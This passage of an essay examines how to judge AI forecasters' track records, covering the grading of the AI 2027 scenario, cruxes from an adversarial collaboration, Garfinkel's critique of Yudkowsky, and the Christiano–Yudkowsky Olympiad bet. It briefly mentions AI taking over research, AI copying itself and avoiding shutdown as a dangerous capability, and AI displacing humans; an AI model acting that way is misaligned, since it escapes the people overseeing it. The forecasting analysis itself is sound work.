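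*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it. Todd writes that what the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. He had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and found that his own forecasts had also been too low. The comparison favours people who expected rapid progress, but it again depends largely on one fact about one period. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, so they might have made the same forecasts even if progress had stalled.

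The most detailed public forecast to have been graded is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters graded its first year themselves in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted faster progress on software benchmarks than occurred, but it was close on revenue, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI when the outcome was about $20 billion. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They judged that the scenario had wrongly predicted a Chinese push to centralise AI development by mid-2026,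 and that its largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.

These grades are useful, but they depend on the authors' own choices. Averaging the February results by prediction instead of by category would have given 75%, or 84% with the median. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The August grading also dropped some older predictions, so the two figures measure slightly different things. One of the outcomes, how much AI speeds up AI research, is the authors' own estimate. The grades also measure the pace of progress relative to the scenario, not the accuracy of the forecast. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date more likely than not, so progress could be slower than in the scenario and still match their probabilities.

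METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If these forecasters are right, their record will look far better in a year than it did in February, mostly because of one development.

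### Questions chosen for their bearing on long-run risk

A more ambitious reply is that forecasters don't need hundreds of questions if they choose the right ones. A question about a near-term event that is much more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one would be as informative as many questions about benchmark scores. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. At the end the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

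They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about that probability. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. If each answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take about 14 answers to halve the disagreement. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each answer adds new information. The institute did not know how correlated the answers would be, and a model that can copy itself would probably settle several questions at once.

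These small effects are less surprising given how far apart the groups were. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Near-term questions seldom provide evidence that strong.

Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, the subjects with the most resolved questions, turned out to be weak cruxes. Both groups already thought AI would very likely outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group), but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

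LEAP's results are somewhat more hopeful. Its median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. But "rapid" here means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, a far larger development than any benchmark result. People who share the median expert's view could learn something important by 2030, though mainly from how fast AI had advanced and much less from who had predicted it.

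## Judging a public figure without a scored record

Many of the people who most influence opinion about AI have never entered a forecasting tournament. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about AI risk for more than twenty years but has mostly avoided giving probabilities for specific dates, and he once called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Anyone who wants to check his record has to piece it together from essays, debates and old mailing lists, and decide which remarks count as predictions and how confident he was in each.

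In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel tried to judge Yudkowsky without a scored record. That spring, Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity", an essay that presented it as virtually certain that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject at length. The wording that early commenters quoted was a little broader, covering anyone smart who had spent "a reasonable amount of time" thinking about it.

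Garfinkel's claim is about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views, not about whether AI is dangerous. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high. He did not claim to have a better track record himself, and he acknowledged that Yudkowsky had often warned people against deferring too much.

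### The six examples

Garfinkel called two of his examples fairly clear-cut, three somewhat disputable and one "somewhat meta".

The clear-cut examples date from around 2000. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to destroy humanity unless someone built superintelligent AI first. Garfinkel understood this expectation to be a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also announced a programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. The nanotechnology did not arrive, and the institute never built the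 AI.

Both predictions were wrong, but people disagree about how much they should count. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the 2001 passage calls its date "only a guess" that depended on funding. He compared the nanotechnology essay to foolish schoolwork, and noted that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel replied that very few young people conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also found the old belief strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one. Garfinkel is right that this was more serious than schoolwork, but a prediction from 1999 is still weak evidence about a person's judgement a quarter of a century later.

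The most substantial of the disputable examples is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team that, with a few deep insights and not much computing power, would write an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself", which would then improve very rapidly. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky allowed that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, though only at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data.

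Hanson was right about computing power and data, which have been central to progress since. But he also praised Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end. Whether AI will improve itself abruptly is still open. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, and attributed mostly to AI, looks like an early version of the feedback Yudkowsky described, but it is happening over months, in a large company with enormous computing resources.

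Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. According to Garfinkel, the arguments of that time had important gaps and relied on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, which many researchers had since begun to doubt. Habryka answered that the basic argument works about as well if the jump takes four years as if it takes a week, and that Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. Events since then haven't settled the disagreement, because humanity's survival to 2026 is consistent with a 50% chance of eventual catastrophe.

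The last disputable example concerns "coherence arguments". These start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. Yudkowsky featured such an argument prominently in a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the theorem hardly restricts what an AI might do, because almost any behaviour maximises something. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had never relied on the theorem alone, and that the real argument is that inefficient agents lose out to efficient ones when they compete.

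The examples about early risk arguments and coherence do not really belong in a track record. A reader has to judge an argument to know whether Yudkowsky overrated it, and track records were attractive because they made this unnecessary.

Garfinkel's "meta" example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. That criticism was only partly fair. In an earlier dialogue, Yudkowsky had mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected nanotechnological war before 2015, and described him as plainly wrong in a way that he noticed. Habryka read this as an admission of error. But the passage is easy to miss, and in it Yudkowsky says little about how the experience should affect his confidence now. He could hardly have acknowledged the disputable examples as mistakes, since according to Habryka he still believed the arguments.

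### What Garfinkel withdrew and what he kept

Garfinkel wrote in the post that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something in it. After a long discussion, he published several corrections.

Most importantly, Garfinkel wrote that he had done little to support his main claim, which was that Yudkowsky's misses at least cancelled out the reasons to give him extra weight. Those reasons were that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended the claim or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also would have made clear that he was criticising how overconfident Yudkowsky had been in the 2000s about sudden jumps, since researchers still disagreed about the jumps themselves. He thought he might drop the coherence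 example, because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more favourable reading of it.

He said he had chosen the examples that came to mind first. Years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists, and got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When he realised he could not show that the examples were typical, he labelled them "cherry-picked" and used them anyway. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

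Labelling the examples does not solve the problem. Someone who makes 50 bold predictions, gives each an 80% chance and is perfectly calibrated will be wrong about ten times. A critic could make this person look unreliable by listing those ten. To show overconfidence, the critic also needs the number of successes and the probabilities the person gave. Garfinkel had neither, and had to infer Yudkowsky's confidence largely from his tone. Garfinkel's examples do show that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong about when dangerous technologies would arrive, which is a good reason to doubt that his record is exceptional. But they can't show that he is less reliable than other researchers, because nobody has searched the others' old writing in the same way.

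Garfinkel stood by the rest and still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions in Yudkowsky's record. He thought many people's views depended on deference to Yudkowsky, since "Death with Dignity" had alarmed readers without offering much new argument. If the alarm was excessive, it could damage people's wellbeing, lead them to neglect other risks and perhaps prompt someone to do something drastic. He therefore thought people should openly discuss the records of influential thinkers.

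### Originality and candour

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, was the most forceful critic of Garfinkel's post. In the comments, he called its central claim "transparently false". He argued that Yudkowsky had done original work on a very difficult subject, and that anyone who does such work in a new field should expect a mixed track record. Most people without embarrassing misses, he said, have none because they never made any big claims.

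Garfinkel replied that being unusually innovative is different from having unusually reliable probabilities. Being the first to take an idea seriously may even count slightly against a person's judgement of it, because people get attached to their own theories and overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early. His example was the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The first person to take it seriously when others were dismissive is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

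We don't know how well a researcher forecasts if they have never made a checkable prediction, so Yudkowsky's misses should not automatically put him below someone with no record. But originality does not help much with Garfinkel's question of whether the chance of everyone dying soon is closer to 5% or 99%. Ngo also cited the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as better evidence than anything in the post. That shift is good evidence only if people changed their minds because of the arguments, because if many of them deferred to Yudkowsky, their agreement partly repeats his opinion.

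Ngo's other objection was that the method penalises people for saying what they themselves think. An all-things-considered view is the probability a person gives after allowing for what others believe. Suppose a researcher's own analysis points to 90%, but most informed people say 10%, so she settles on an all-things-considered view of 30%. If the event does not happen, publishing 90% gives her a Brier score of 0.81 and publishing 30% gives her 0.09, though her insight is the same either way. Ngo argued that it is hard to distinguish an overconfident thinker from one who publishes only her own reasoning. If readers favour people who report all-things-considered views, they may defer to people who are themselves deferring to others, while people doing original work lose influence.

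Shah agreed that people's stated beliefs are an imperfect guide, and rated them only three out of ten for how well they predict the value of someone's future advice. But he rated them five out of ten for ease of checking, higher than any alternative he considered. Ngo's point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's misses charitably, but also a reason not to copy his current probability, since it may not account for what other informed people think.

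### Weighing worldviews and their advice

Ngo proposed deferring to a thinker's whole worldview, the connected set of beliefs that leads him to recommend some actions over others, rather than to his individual probabilities. He accepted that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought a reader should correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's worldview significant weight. On this view, it matters more whether a thinker has identified the right considerations than whether his probabilities are exact.

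Shah replied that probabilities can make an enormous difference to decisions. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. At that probability, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one in 10,000 possible futures, because AI destroys humanity in all the others. For Shah, who put the chance of doom below 50%, it matters in more than half of them. Ngo answered that a reader who adopts Yudkowsky's probability should also adopt his low opinion of how much money can achieve in AI safety. Adopting only the probability leads to advice that nobody in the debate would give.

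Ngo then worked through an example, an organisation that would help Yudkowsky do his research. He assumed that its value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. A reader who treats Yudkowsky as just another researcher will use a figure of about 0.1. Another reader assumes that Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of two, which reduces his 90% to 45%, and gives this corrected view 30% of the weight. Her figure is

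0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The two readers' valuations of the organisation differ by a factor of about two, whereas the gap between Yudkowsky and everyone else is a factor of nine. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in such funding decisions.

Shah called this a crazy way to compare costs and benefits. If supporters of a deworming charity were 70% sure of their case and a critic was 50% sure, the same method would imply that they disagree about the charity's value by a factor of only 1.4. They might disagree by far more, because that value also depends on how much good the charity does if the supporters are right, and on what else the money could buy.

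Shah later restated the proposal in a form he found reasonable. The reader chooses a panel of people, gives each a weight, and divides her resources among the actions they recommend in proportion to the weights. But he pointed out that the weights still matter a great deal, since reducing one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources, or $2 million of a $10 million budget. Ngo thought the practical effect would be smaller, because advocates of each worldview could give up influence over decisions they care little about in return for influence over those they think crucial. Shah answered that advocates of every worldview want money and time, and that more for one worldview means less for another.

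Shah's argument is stronger. Compromise can prevent waste, but it doesn't increase the budget. Ngo's approach is still useful for a foundation, which can fund several kinds of work at once, but it is less useful for someone who has to choose one career or wants to know how worried to be.

It also doesn't remove the need for track records, because the weights have to be based on something. Ngo would ideally base them on how well each person's past advice would have worked out. In a later essay he conceded that there is usually much less evidence about advice than about predictions, so people will mostly have to use predictions instead. He would give more credit for being original and right about the general direction than for precise calibration. By that standard, Yudkowsky does very well for taking advanced AI seriously long before most people did, but badly on nanotechnology and computing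 power.

### A forecast that resolved

One of Yudkowsky's disagreements did produce a clear test. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance more gradually, had surprising difficulty finding a near-term event on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before AI ends the world, but none would settle the matter soon. They eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

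Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own forecast as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, which he defined as usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed terms for the bet on the page of a prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, spend no more than 4.5 hours on each day's problems, and earn gold from complete solutions alone. Its makers could not run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

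OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the company tested its model in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The model scored 35 of 42 points by solving five of the six problems, so partial credit made no difference. It failed on the sixth, which fits Christiano's low forecast for the hardest problem. Outsiders could not check that OpenAI had left the system unchanged after seeing the problems, but Christiano had said he would give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week. The two men had based their forecasts on a public challenge that also required the AI to be open-source, but both had set that condition aside. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the market resolved "yes".

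Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who began with equal confidence in both and took their numbers at face value should move to odds of 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1:1 in Christiano's favour, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano originally proposed these changes in weight. A commenter thought them far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05 for a gold. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much in either direction.

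The Brier scores provide another estimate. Yudkowsky scored 0.71 on this question and Christiano 0.85, a gap of 0.14. Under the assumptions used earlier to turn scores into weights, a reader should treat only about one forty-fifth of a single-question gap as a difference in forecasting skill.

| Method | Yudkowsky's weight after the gold, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| Full factor of two | 67% |
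| Brier scores, adjusted for having one question | 52% |
| The commenter's factor of 1.05 | 51% |

The lower figures are more sensible. Both men thought a gold unlikely, and neither had studied the question for long. Christiano said that his forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on whether AI progress in general is gradual. Yudkowsky's number was not unusual. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%, and another gave 30%. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament were about as doubtful as Christiano.

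Christiano expected a gold to change his views about AI much more. He wrote that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky could have earned more credit by giving a higher forecast. Christiano invited him to raise it before the result was known, but he left it at 16%. If he had raised it to one in three, a gold would have favoured him by a factor of about four.
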